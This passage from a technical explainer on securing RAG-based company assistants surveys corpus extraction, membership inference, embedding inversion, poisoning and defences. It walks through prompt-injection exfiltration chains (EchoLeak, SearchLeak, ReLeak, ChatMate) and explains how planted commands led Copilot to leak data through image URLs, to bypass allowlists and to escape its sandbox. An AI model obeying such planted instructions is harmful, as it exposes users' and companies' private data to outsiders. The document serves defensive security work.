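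To extract whatever they could, the attackers used random web text for the first part of each query. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 250 queries retrieved 452 different emails out of a possible 500, and 116 of the queries made the model copy at least 20 tokens word for word. When they targeted personal details such as phone numbers and email addresses, 250 queries to Llama 2 13B produced 256 of them. In a test that targeted conversations about particular diseases, Llama 2 7B disclosed 105 conversations with the command and still disclosed 42 without it.

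Zeng and colleagues also found that RAG can protect what a model memorised in training, even though it can expose what the company puts in the corpus. A small model trained on the Enron emails completed 213 of 1,000 emails from their opening words, but only 33 to 70 when the prompt also contained text retrieved from another collection.

In March 2024, Qi, Zhang and colleagues tried the extraction attack on 25 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people build around their own files. All 25 leaked, 17 on the first query and the rest on the second, at about 750 words per query. These assistants search by calling a tool, so they aren't strictly single-shot, but text still passes from file to prompt to answer in the same way. In a further test, 100 queries recovered 42% of a 77,000-word book and 3% of a 1,569,000-word Wikipedia collection. Those shares come to roughly 32,000 and 51,000 words,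 so the percentages differ mainly because the sources differ in size. A small corpus is therefore at greater risk of being stolen in full.

Newer models haven't removed the problem. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, ran six published attacks, with 200 queries each, on systems built around models that included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. They found that the leak is close to a product of two shares:

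$$
\text{leaked}\approx\text{coverage}\times\text{trigger rate}
$$

Coverage is the number of different passages the queries retrieve, divided by the most that 200 queries could retrieve. The trigger rate is the share of queries that make the model reproduce retrieved text. The table shows the results on Enron emails for one attack, which uses keywords from earlier answers to choose its next question.

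| Model | Coverage | Trigger rate | Product | Leak observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86% | 99% | 85% | 83% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 81% | 59% | 48% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 12% | 9% | 7% |

A leak of 83% means the attacker got 83% of what 200 perfectly efficient queries could have fetched, which may be a small part of a large corpus. Coverage varies little between models, so the differences in leakage come mostly from how readily each model obeys the command. DeepSeek-V3 is less safe than the table suggests, because another of the six attacks obtained 64% from it on the same emails.

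Among the models tested, those that scored higher on a standard test of following instructions also tended to leak more. The correlation was 0.58, which accounts for only about a third of the variation. It is still a reason to doubt that better models alone will fix the leak, because a user's request to copy private documents is also an instruction.

### Checking the question and the answer

In an input check, a second language model judges each question before the search begins. In *LeakDojo*'s tests, this cut leakage from five of the six attacks to below 1% of the maximum, and from the sixth to 2%. The original requests are easy to catch because they openly ask for a copy. When Zhang, Dong and colleagues disguised the requests as harmless tasks, leakage past the same check was between 11% and 60%, depending on the attack. An output check, which blocks answers that overlap too heavily with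 the retrieved passages, reduced this to between 3% and 30%. These figures come from one model and one collection of financial questions.

The output check looks for copied wording, but confidentiality usually concerns facts. A salary is only five or six digits long, so a paraphrased answer can disclose it without copying the document's wording. Zeng and colleagues saw this when they had a model summarise the retrieved documents before answering. Summaries roughly halved the amount that random queries could extract, but they did little against queries aimed at personal details, and on the Enron emails the number of details disclosed rose. A good summary keeps the important facts, which were what the attacker wanted.

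A company can also set a minimum similarity between question and passage, so that the search returns only close matches. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, compared this with an input check, a secrecy instruction and summarising, and found it the strongest of the four. A minimum cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 stopped almost all extraction at the search stage, but also excluded many passages that honest users needed. A minimum of 0.3 made attacks with unnatural wording much less effective, but it had little effect on the two attacks that asked about subjects in the corpus, because their questions typically scored about 0.4.

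### Why checks on each question miss a copied corpus

In one of these two attacks, called IKEA, the attacker asks ordinary questions, learns from the answers and moves on to neighbouring topics, without ever asking the model to repeat anything. The input check that blocked most of the other attacks in Qi, Sahu and colleagues' benchmark did not block IKEA, because no single question looked suspicious. The attacker gets less of each document this way, since the answers are paraphrases rather than verbatim copies.

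Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, made the questioning systematic. Their program keeps a map of everything the answers have revealed and looks for gaps. If the map shows a repair for two software faults but none for a third, the next question asks how to repair the third. The program tries to maximise the share of the corpus that its *B* questions retrieve between them:

$$
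\text{coverage}=\frac{\big|\bigcup_{t=1}^{B}D_k(q_t)\big|}{|D|}\;\le\;\frac{kB}{|D|}
$$

Here *D<sub>k</sub>(q<sub>t</sub>)* is the set of documents retrieved for question *t*, and |*D*| is the size of the corpus. The inequality holds because each question retrieves at most *k* documents. Within 1,000 questions, the attack reached 66.8% of the corpus on average and 84.4% at best, across four collections and four models. These figures count documents that entered the prompt, not text the attacker recovered from the answers. To test how useful the answers were, Yao and colleagues built a rival assistant from them, and its replies scored up to 0.70 for similarity to the original's.

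Each of the thousand questions could have come from an honest customer. The harm comes from the answers combined, so a check that considers one question at a time misses it. The inequality suggests two controls that don't depend on how questions are worded. The first is a limit on *B*. Suppose the corpus holds 20,000 passages and the assistant retrieves five per question. Copying it all takes at least 4,000 questions, so a limit of 100 a day extends the theft to at least 40 days, although ten accounts working together could finish in four. The same limit does little to protect a corpus of 500 passages, which 100 questions could copy in a day.

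The second control is a running count of how many different passages each account has drawn on. Most employees return to the same few subjects, whereas someone copying the corpus keeps retrieving passages new to that account. The count will sometimes flag a diligent new recruit, so it is better used to prompt a human review than to block accounts automatically. Research has neglected this kind of gradual leakage. Of the 56 works that Xu and colleagues classify mainly as defences, only two protect against effects that build up over many unknown queries. One of them, SEAL-Tag, tracks the evidence disclosed across a series of questions.

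### Testing whether a document is in the corpus

Sometimes the existence of a document is secret. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a document uses the assistant's answers to try to work out whether the company's files include it. For example, an employee who has obtained a draft redundancy plan might try to find out whether it is in those files. Unlike in extraction, the attacker already has the text. People with legitimate grievances can use the same method, for instance to find out whether a firm has indexed their personal data.

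Early attempts to find out whether a system held a particular document asked the model directly whether its context contained the text, or compared its output with the text. Their odd wording made them easy to detect. Naseh and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This!*, wrote natural questions that the system could answer reliably only if it retrieved the document. Thirty questions were enough, and they cost less than two cents per document. Simple detectors flagged earlier attacks up to 76 times as often as these questions.

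A calculation shows why thirty questions are enough. Suppose the assistant answers 80% of them correctly when it has the plan and 40%, through luck or general knowledge, when it doesn't. The expected scores are then 24 and 12. If the answers are independent, an attacker who treats a score of 18 or more as proof will wrongly conclude that an absent plan is present 2% of the time, and will miss a present one less than 1% of the time. The 40% assumption fails if the corpus contains a memo that repeats most of the plan, because the assistant will then score well without the plan itself.

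Filtering by permission before retrieval defeats the test for any document the employee can't open, because the search runs as if the document weren't there. For documents users are allowed to open, the defence has to make it harder to tell whether the document is there. Xu and colleagues list two methods, Mirabel and Ensemble Privacy Defense, that suppress the signals such attacks rely on. An input check is a poor substitute when the attacker's questions look like ordinary ones.

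### Recovering text from stolen embeddings

Someone who obtains a copy of the vector database, perhaps from a misplaced backup or a careless hosting firm, may be able to recover private text from it without asking the assistant anything. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) showed how to reverse embeddings, which developers have sometimes treated as scrambled text. The program guesses the text, then repeatedly embeds the guess, compares the result with the stolen embedding and corrects the guess. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly, and it recovered patients' full names from a set of clinical notes. Passages in a company's index are usually longer and harder to recover word for word, but 32 tokens is a sentence or two, which is enough to contain a name and a diagnosis.

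That attack requires the thief to run the embedding model that produced the database. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) weakens this requirement with a method that translates embeddings from an unknown model into the space of a known one. The method works because different models arrange texts in similar patterns, and it doesn't need examples of the same text embedded by both models. The translated embeddings didn't reproduce whole documents, but they carried enough information to classify them and infer some of their contents. Keeping the name of the embedding model secret is therefore weak protection for a stolen database.

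Embeddings therefore need the same protection as the files they came from. Encrypting the disk protects a lost backup if the key isn't lost with it, but it doesn't stop an intruder who can query the running database, which has to decrypt the embeddings to compare them. Xu and colleagues mention a system, ppRAG, whose encryption preserves the distances between embeddings, so that a server can search them without the originals. Those distances still show which texts lie close together. Jha and colleagues' method uses this pattern, so such a scheme needs testing against attacks of that kind.

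### Differential privacy and its price

The defences so far block particular attacks. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one document can affect what comes out, whatever the attacker asks. Take two corpora, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one contains a document the other lacks. A randomised system *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

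$$
\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta
$$

The smaller *ε* is, the less the document can affect the answer, and *δ* is a small allowance for failure. Let *S* be all the answers that would convince an attacker that the redundancy plan is in the corpus. Suppose *ε* is 1, *δ* is negligible, and the attacker wrongly concludes that the plan is present 1% of the time when it is absent. The attacker can then detect the plan at most 2.7% of the time when it is present, because the limit is 1% multiplied by *e*, which is about 2.7. An attacker asking the thirty questions in the last example would detect it more than 99% of the time.

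One way to meet the definition is to divide the retrieved documents into groups and have the model propose the next word from each group separately. Each proposal counts as one vote, and the system adds random noise to the vote counts before outputting the word with the highest total. One document can change only its own group's vote, and the noise hides the effect of a single vote.

Differential privacy also makes answers worse, because it limits how much any one document can affect them. Suppose only the IT handbook gives the help desk's number. Without the handbook, the assistant would have almost no chance of producing the number. With it, a private system with *ε* = 1 may be at most 2.7 times as likely to do so, which is still almost no chance. No algorithm can avoid this, because it follows from the definition of differential privacy. A differentially private assistant can report what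 200 emails say about travel expenses, but it can't reliably give information that appears on only one page, which is a large part of what a company wants it to find. The guarantee also covers only one document at a time. If 50 emails discuss the same employee's illness, the limit on what they reveal together is far looser.

Repeated questions also weaken the protection. In the simplest accounting, the *ε* values of successive answers add up. Two hundred answers at *ε* = 0.1 come to 20, and *e*<sup>20</sup> is about 485 million, so the bound guarantees almost no privacy. Tighter accounting slows the growth but doesn't stop it, so a system would eventually have to stop answering to keep its guarantee. DP-SynRAG, the other defence in Xu and colleagues' survey that addresses accumulated leakage, instead uses its whole privacy budget once, to produce an artificial corpus. Users can then ask that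 corpus any number of questions without further privacy loss, although it can't be relied on to contain facts that appeared in only one original document.

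## How displaying an answer can send data to an outsider

The outsider who emailed the company has no login, so she can't question the assistant or read its answers. But she can still receive private data from it if the chat window loads pictures from the internet. Security researchers call sending private data to someone who isn't entitled to it "exfiltration".

Most chat windows display answers written in Markdown, a notation that marks headings, links and images with punctuation. Markdown identifies an image by its web address. To show the image, the reader's browser sends a request to the server named in the address. The request includes the rest of the address, and whoever runs the server can read it in the log. If the address ends with a manager's salary, the salary reaches the server even if no image exists there. For a link, the browser sends the same kind of request only when the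 reader clicks.

The model only produces text and calls no tools. The browser makes the request because it loads images automatically. An image address can easily hold 2,000 characters, or roughly 300 words, enough for a password or a short list of salaries.

### The chain in the staff assistant

Suppose the outsider sends another email, worded as a guide to managers' pay and containing a command to the model. An HR manager asks the assistant how regional managers' pay has changed since last year. The search returns four passages from the payroll spreadsheet and one from the email. Filtering by permission doesn't help, because the HR manager is allowed to read both. The model follows the command and ends its answer with an image whose address contains the salaries. The HR manager's browser requests the image from the outsider's server, and the outsider reads the salaries in the server's log.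 The HR manager sees a correct answer and perhaps a broken picture.

The company could interrupt this chain at any of six points. One control is a content security policy, with which a web page gives the browser a list of the sites from which it may load images and other material.

| Step | Control that breaks the chain here | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The ingestion program adds the email to the corpus | Leave outside mail out of the index | The assistant can't answer questions about that mail |
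| The search puts the email beside the payroll passages | Answer from internal or outside sources, never both at once | Staff often want to compare the two |
| The model obeys the command | Detect commands, or train the model to ignore them | Some commands get through |
| The application passes the answer to the browser | Show plain text, or remove external images and links | Removal code may miss some ways of writing them |
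| The browser requests the image | Content security policy | A permitted site may forward the request |
| The request reaches the outsider's server | Permit only sites that don't forward requests | Large sites offer many services, and some of them do |

These controls differ in how much they can promise. Let *R* be the event that the email and something private reach the same prompt, *O* the event that the model writes the private data into an address, and *F* the event that the data then reaches the outsider. The chance of a leak is

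$$
P(\text{leak})=P(R)\times P(O\mid R)\times P(F\mid R,O)
$$

Suppose employees ask 10,000 questions a month, the prompt contains both the outsider's email and private data in 1% of cases, and the model follows the email's instructions in 40% of those. If the window loads any image, the outsider receives private data 40 times a month. If better training cuts the 40% to 2%, she still receives it twice, and once may be enough. If the window never contacts outside servers, she receives nothing this way, however the model behaves.

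Microsoft (2025), describing its own defences, similarly distinguished probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. It classed blocking image exfiltration as deterministic. However, that guarantee covers only the routes the designers thought of, and researchers have repeatedly found other routes in Microsoft's own assistant.

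### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs built a working version of this chain, called EchoLeak, against Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their email, files, internal web pages and Teams chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how an outsider could send one email to a company and extract whatever else was in the prompt, including earlier messages in the conversation. The attack needed only a single question and answer. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, note that Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so the attack used the displayed answer to send the data out.

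The email first had to reach the prompt. The researchers made it long and covered many subjects that employees ask about, such as onboarding and leave, so that each passage gave it another chance to match a question. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but Ravia gives no retrieval rate.

Three of Microsoft's controls should have stopped the attack. Its detector for injected commands missed the email, which read like a request to a human colleague. Its code for removing external links and images recognised one way of writing them in Markdown but not another. The content security policy stopped the browser from contacting the researchers' server directly, but allowed it to contact a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received. The browser sent the data to this service, which passed it on to the researchers' server.

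Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted sender makes the model use data the sender could not open. This is another confused deputy problem, in which the model uses an employee's access on behalf of an outsider. He recommends detectors designed for this pattern. Aim had already developed some, so it had a commercial interest in the diagnosis.

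Reddy and Gujral favour having Copilot answer from internal documents by default and include outside mail only when the user asks for it. Under that default, EchoLeak's email would never have been in the same prompt as the private files. The protection is lost, though, when an employee makes an ordinary request such as comparing a supplier's email with an internal budget. Reddy and Gujral's ratings of this and other defences are theoretical, because they worked from published accounts and ran no experiments.

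EchoLeak was a demonstration, and no one has reported a real theft that used it. Aim Labs told Microsoft privately, Microsoft fixed its servers in May 2025, and both published the details on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed none of them had been affected. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both recorded the attack as needing no action by the victim, which is true in that nobody had to open the email or click anything, though an employee still had to ask a question that retrieved the email.

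EchoLeak used a known route. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which an emailed command made Copilot gather private data and place it in a link. The user then had to click the link, and EchoLeak's main advance was to remove that step. Microsoft fixed the earlier flaw in July 2024. Amazon dealt with a similar leak in its assistant Q for Business by no longer displaying links.

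### SearchLeak

A year later, *SearchLeak* (2026), by the data-security company Varonis, described an attack chain that needed no planted document. The attacker sends the victim a link to Microsoft's Copilot search page. The page's address can include a query, which Copilot treated as a prompt from the user. One click made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put the result in an image address. Tools that screen links for fraud were unlikely to flag the link because it led to Microsoft.

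Cleaning the corpus would have made no difference here, because the command arrived with the question. Controls on the displayed answer still apply, since they don't depend on where the command came from. Microsoft had such a control, which reformatted each answer so that the browser would show any image address as plain text. But the reformatting happened only when the answer was complete. Copilot streams its answers, displaying each piece as the model generates it, so the browser sent the request for the image before the address was reformatted.

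The content security policy again blocked the attacker's server but failed to stop the leak, because it permitted Bing, whose image search fetches any picture address it receives. Bing had been on the list of permitted sites that Ravia published in 2025. Closing the Teams route after EchoLeak had apparently left this similar one open.

Varonis's demonstration took only the subject line of an email, but subject lines often contain one-time login codes. The researchers say the same method could also take meeting details and company files. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* reports that Microsoft fixed its servers in early June 2026, before Varonis published on 15 June, and that administrators did not need to take any action. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) found no public evidence of exploitation at that point.

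In December 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* covered ReLeak, a set of three more chains that the EchoLeak team, by then at Cato AI Labs, had demonstrated. One again involved Bing. A command in an email led Copilot to write an image address, and Bing passed the data to the attacker's server by fetching that address. Microsoft patched this chain on 15 November, five months after it fixed SearchLeak. Cato knew of no affected customers. Microsoft has fixed each reported chain, but new ones have kept appearing, which suggests that patching them one by one doesn't remove the weakness they share.

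### ChatMate and the features it needed

An image request carries data in one direction, but ChatMate, a demonstration by the data-security firm Rubrik, let an attacker converse with a victim's Copilot. Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, describes an employee who asks Copilot about a document that contains hidden instructions. An attacker can then question the employee's Copilot, read the complete answers and decide what to ask next. According to benarent's notes on Lahav's conference talk, the attacker in the demonstration asked about the victim's calendar, learned of a meeting about acquiring a company, and then asked about that company. The victim saw only an answer to the original request.

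This attack required much more than a chat window. Copilot has a code interpreter, which lets the model write a program, run it in an isolated environment called a sandbox, and read the output. The hidden instructions led the model to run the attacker's program. The sandbox had no internet access, but the program used flaws in Microsoft's cloud software to escape to the underlying server, which was connected to the internet. The program could then send answers out over that connection and receive new questions. The questions reached the model as program output, which the document had told it to treat as its next instructions. The exchange could continue until Copilot reached its limit on turns.

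Without a code interpreter, the document would have had no program to run and the attacker would have had no server to reach. If Copilot had run the program but ignored the instructions in its output, the attacker could have taken only the documents that Copilot placed in the sandbox during that session. Because Copilot followed those instructions, the attacker could also access the victim's mail, calendar and chats. Although the employee only asked about a document, the product that answered was an agent. ChatMate couldn't work against a single-shot pipeline, which has neither a tool nor a loop.

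Lahav doesn't claim that ChatMate was the first attack to control an assistant remotely. An earlier Varonis attack, Reprompt, used Copilot's ordinary internet access to send it follow-up instructions based on its previous replies. In ChatMate, by contrast, a person typed the questions and read the full answers, and the attacker created the connection by breaking out of the sandbox.

Rubrik reported the flaw in February 2026, and Microsoft fixed its servers in April and paid a $48,000 reward, according to HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*. Callahan, at the news site Forkast, dates the patch to June. *Phantom Keystrokes* (Fiehler, 2026), Rubrik's own summary, confirms that the fix came before publication. None of these accounts mentions a victim. One of the ReLeak chains later sent data out of the code interpreter through another gap in the sandbox, which Microsoft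 closed in September.

### Making the display safe

The simplest control is to show answers as plain text, so that the browser displays an image's address without requesting anything from it. The application must also not turn addresses into clickable links, and the company has to watch where answers go next, because many messaging programs automatically fetch a preview of any address pasted into them.

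Answers displayed as plain text can still have the clickable sources that employees need for checking them, because ordinary code, rather than the model, can create the links. The application has a record of which five passages it retrieved and where each came from. When the model writes "source 2", the code can turn that into a link to the handbook using the recorded address. The model writes no part of the link, so a planted command can't add a salary to it. The code should link only to internal documents, however, since the outsider could otherwise get a link to her own website displayed as a source.

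A company that wants images and links in answers can remove the external ones. Checkmarx, a software-security firm, quotes Google as saying that Gemini doesn't display images from external addresses, which prevents leaks like EchoLeak that need no click. Clickable links need a separate rule. Searching an answer for familiar patterns is unreliable, as EchoLeak shows, because Markdown offers several ways to write the same image. It is safer to have a program convert the whole answer into a list of elements, such as headings, paragraphs and links, and display only the permitted kinds. An image written in an unusual way still becomes an image element, which the program drops.

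An allowlist, which names the sites that software may contact, can still let data out through a permitted site. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the permitted site fetched an address supplied to it, a weakness called server-side request forgery. Varonis recommends reviewing every permitted site for services that do this. A permitted site can also let data out if it hosts outsiders' pages. Copilot's policy permitted every address under sharepoint.com, including any Microsoft customer's site, and the EchoLeak researchers found a route through a SharePoint site that an attacker controlled. This route was less practical than the one through Teams because the victim first had to accept an invitation.

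Reddy and Gujral suggest fetching images through the company's own server, which would accept only addresses with a short-lived digital signature. The application must sign only addresses that trusted code chose. If it signs any address that appears in an answer, the server will fetch the one containing the salaries.

A content security policy is a useful second barrier, because the browser enforces it even when the removal code misses something. The staff assistant could permit images only from its own server, so the company wouldn't have to judge the services of large outside sites. The policy doesn't stop a reader from clicking a link, though. It also doesn't affect requests made by other computers, so it couldn't prevent Teams or Bing from forwarding what the browser sent them.

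Streaming adds a condition to all of these checks. Write *y*<sub>1:*t*</sub> for the first *t* tokens of an answer that is *n* tokens long, and *g* for the code that prepares text for display. The window is safe only if

$$
g(y_{1:t})\ \text{causes no outside request, for every } t=1,\dots,n
$$

In SearchLeak, Microsoft's code met this condition only at *t* = *n*, when the answer was finished. One remedy is to hold back text from the first character that might begin an image or link until the element is complete, then check it and display or discard it. Readers would rarely notice the delay. Another remedy is to use a display program that can't load outside images, so that no partial answer can trigger a request.

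### Retrieval-only applies to the whole application

Programs other than the chat window may also handle an answer. In another ReLeak chain, Copilot put private data into a web address inside a file it created, and Microsoft's background software requested the address while processing the file. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* notes that this could happen after the conversation had ended. The researchers reproduced it with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, and Microsoft patched it on 11 November. No policy in the user's browser could have blocked the request, because the browser didn't make it. The user's company might not have seen the request in its network records either. *Compositional Threat Analysis* makes that point about ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on a ChatGPT research agent, where the request came from the provider's servers.

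If the staff assistant's window loads any image the model names, anyone who can influence the answer can send a message to an outside server, much as they could through a tool call, even though the model has no tools. The same applies if the assistant saves its answers to files that another program scans for links, or displays them on an administrator's screen that loads images. "Retrieval-only" therefore has to describe the whole application, including every program that processes the answer, and not just the model. The staff assistant is retrieval-only if none of those programs will contact an address, run code or change a record because of something the model wrote.

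## Protecting the corpus and the retrieval step

In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 of the 64 attack papers study attacks that begin by planting content in the corpus, but only four of the 56 defence papers address that stage. Two of those four trace a bad answer after the event. The other two control what enters the corpus. D-RAG decentralises source records and access control, and Proof-Carrying Answers attaches cryptographic evidence of origin to the path from document to answer. Another 33 defence papers cover passages during or after retrieval, and 19 cover confidentiality. These counts overstate how neglected corpus protection is, because researchers rarely write AI papers about ordinary engineering such as file permissions. Still, a company will find many more measurements of how to filter out bad documents than of how to keep them out of the corpus.

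### Deciding what enters the corpus

The company could limit the ingestion program to a list of approved sources instead of letting it index all incoming email. The list could include the IT handbook, which only the IT department can edit, and a policy folder with a named owner in HR. This decision is separate from who may read a document, since all staff should be able to read the handbook but very few should be able to change it. With email excluded, the assistant can no longer answer questions about what a supplier wrote last week.

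Each passage also needs a record of the file it came from, the version, the date and the account that saved it. Code should take the author from the login or from the mail server's check of the sender's domain, never from the text, because anyone can end an email with "IT Service Desk". These records don't stop attacks by themselves, but the company needs them to favour the handbook over an email and to find out what else a bad sender has contributed.

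A digital signature makes the record hard to forge. The IT department's software computes a number from the page's exact text and a secret key, and the ingestion program checks that number with a matching public key. If someone changes one digit of the phone number, the check fails. Because the signature covers the whole page, the program has to run the check before it splits the page into passages. It then has to protect its own record of the result.

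A valid signature proves that whoever held the key signed this exact text, not that the text is true. The outsider can validly sign an email that contains the wrong number, and an IT employee can sign a page with a typo. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks*, which takes its principles from a software consultancy, treats data integrity as preventing changes to a message in transit, and a false message can pass that test. A signature helps against falsehoods only when the company adds a rule about authority, such as accepting help-desk numbers only from pages signed by the IT department. The outsider then has to steal the key or persuade someone in IT to sign her number.

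The company can hold useful outside material back until someone approves it. If 2,000 emails arrive each day and each takes a minute to review, reviewing them all would take 33 hours a day, so people can check only a selection. The best candidates are documents containing details that would do harm if false, such as phone numbers and bank accounts, which the reviewer has to compare with another source. Each approval should cover a single version of the file, because otherwise an author could get a harmless page approved and change it afterwards.

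Reviewers also need to check the text the model will receive, because documents can contain text that doesn't show on the page and extraction software copies it anyway. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) lists invisible content that survives ingestion and splitting among the threats to a RAG system. The ingestion program can check for such content by rendering the page as an image, recognising the text in the image, and flagging any extracted text that is missing from it. Removing the flagged text also removes some useful text, such as image descriptions for blind readers, and the check doesn't catch lies in visible text.

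### Giving outside material its own index

If staff do need to ask about outside mail, the company can keep that mail in a second index and limit how many places it gets in the prompt. Suppose the assistant retrieves ten passages, eight from internal documents and at most two from outside mail. The outsider can send 500 emails about password resets, all tuned to rank highly, and still fill only two places, whereas in a single index she might fill all ten. The limit works even if nobody recognises her emails as hostile, because the code only has to check that they came from outside.

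The company can be stricter and search the second index only when the user asks for it, as Reddy and Gujral suggested for Copilot. Neither arrangement stops an insider, or an outsider who has taken over an employee's account. Outside content can also get into the internal index in the course of ordinary work, when an employee saves an outsider's attachment to the shared drive. If the ingestion program records the employee as the author, the attachment counts as an internal document, so the program has to record the original source with the copy.

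### Looking for planted passages among the results

After the search, a filter can check the results for signs of an attack. Removing exact duplicates and improbable text did little against PoisonedRAG, so later filters compare the passages with one another. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that false documents an attacker generates for the same question tend to resemble each other more than legitimate ones do.

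Their filter first splits the retrieved passages into two groups with k-means, which assigns each passage's embedding to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. If the embeddings in one group are suspiciously close together, the filter measures how much wording the passages in that group share. It discards near copies, which share a lot. If the group contains one planted passage and some legitimate ones, they share little wording, and the filter keeps them all to avoid losing the legitimate ones.

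In the second stage, the model writes down information about the question from its training. It then compares this with the remaining passages, groups the statements that agree, and drops those that conflict or are irrelevant. It then chooses whether to base its answer on its training or on the passages. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave the attacker's answer on Natural Questions.

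| Planted passages per question | No defence | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

The first stage works well against groups of similar passages but poorly against a single passage, because there are no other passages for it to resemble. Together, the two stages took about twice as long as an undefended system and raised accuracy from 71% to 82% when there was no attack.

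Much of the second stage's success probably comes from the model's memory. The questions are about public facts, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 70% of them correctly with no documents. No model has learned this company's help-desk number, so the second stage couldn't check the outsider's email against memory and would have to rely on the passages alone.

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, call it unrealistic to assume that planted documents form a separate cluster, since attackers will try to make them resemble honest ones. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) relies on the same assumption, but clusters the whole corpus before retrieval and removes documents too close to the centre of a cluster. Zhou and colleagues did test planted passages that varied in style and reasoning, and at most 9% of those attacks succeeded against another small model. But the test used public facts and measured both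 stages together, so it doesn't show that the clustering itself was effective against these passages.

Clustering can also remove the wrong group. If the handbook page exists in three yearly versions that differ by a few words, those versions form the tight cluster, and the filter may discard them and keep the outsider's email. If varied planted passages outnumber the genuine ones, any check that relies on agreement between passages will favour the attacker. RAGShield, another defence in Xu and colleagues' survey, compares numerical claims across sources and over time. It could flag a help-desk number that first appeared last week in one email, but it would also flag a genuine new number, so someone would have to check with IT.

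### Giving each passage one vote

The filters above offer no guarantee, because they depend on recognising some feature of the attack. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which limits the effect of a hostile passage whatever it contains. The model answers the question separately from each passage, and code then combines the answers. If one of ten retrieved passages is planted, it can corrupt only one of the ten answers.

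The guarantee is easiest to derive for multiple-choice questions, where combining the answers means counting votes. Take the ten passages from the two indexes, and suppose that both outside places contain hostile emails. Of the eight honest passages, six support answer A, one supports answer B, and one doesn't address the question, so the model abstains. The attacker does best by adding both hostile votes to B. That gives B three votes against A's six, and A wins whatever the emails say. In general, if the leading answer has *v*<sub>1</sub> honest votes, the runner-up has *v*<sub>2</sub> and there are *k′* hostile passages, the leader is safe when

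$$
v_1 > v_2 + k'
$$

If a third hostile passage replaced one of A's supporters, A would still win by five votes to four. Replacing another supporter with a fourth hostile passage would break the guarantee, because A would keep four votes and B could have five. Only *k* − *k′* of the *k* passages are honest, so the leader can have at most *k* − *k′* honest votes. The condition therefore fails once half of the passages are hostile, even if all the honest ones agree.

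This protects the answer from change but doesn't ensure that the answer is correct. If six legitimate passages repeat an old phone number, the vote will preserve it. Xiang and colleagues therefore measure certified accuracy, the share of questions for which the answer is correct and provably stays correct under any attack of the stated size, even if the attacker knows the model, the corpus, the question and the defence.

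Open questions are harder because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. For these, RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It keeps the frequent keywords and asks the model to answer from them without the passages. Each hostile passage can raise a keyword's count by at most one. Suppose a keyword needs three mentions to be kept and one passage is hostile. Keywords with three or more honest mentions always stay, those with one or none never do, and the attacker controls only those with exactly two honest mentions. To certify an answer, a program tries every combination of these borderline keywords and checks the worst result.

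A second method works during generation. At each step, the model computes the probability of each possible next token separately for each passage, and the code adds up each token's probabilities across the passages. A hostile passage can add at most 1 to a token's total, so hostile passages can't overturn a large enough lead. When no token has a clear lead, the code can use the token that the model would have chosen without any documents.

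With one hostile passage among ten, certified accuracy was 69% to 71% on multiple-choice questions about recent news and 31% to 38% when the same kind of question had an open answer. On Natural Questions it was 26% to 36%. For many of the remaining open questions, the program couldn't prove that the answer was safe, which doesn't mean that an attack would succeed. When Xiang and colleagues tried false documents and embedded commands on the two sets of open questions, the attacker's answer appeared at most 15% of the time, compared with 37% to 97% without the defence. Without an attack, accuracy stayed close to an ordinary system's in most of these tests, but it dropped more for writing short biographies. The tests used 100 questions per set, or 50 for biographies, and small models from 2023.

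In one set of tests, responses took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as those of an ordinary system. Ten calls don't take ten times as long, because each contains a single passage and they can run at the same time. Zhou and colleagues tested the keyword version, which made 11 calls, and found it 11 to 12 times slower, possibly because they ran the calls one after another. A company should therefore measure the slowdown on its own system before choosing or rejecting the method.

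### When only one document has the answer

The vote works only if the honest passages that answer the question outnumber the hostile ones. If only the IT handbook gives the help-desk number, the model abstains on the other seven internal passages, and the outsider's two emails outvote the handbook two to one. With one email, the vote would be tied.

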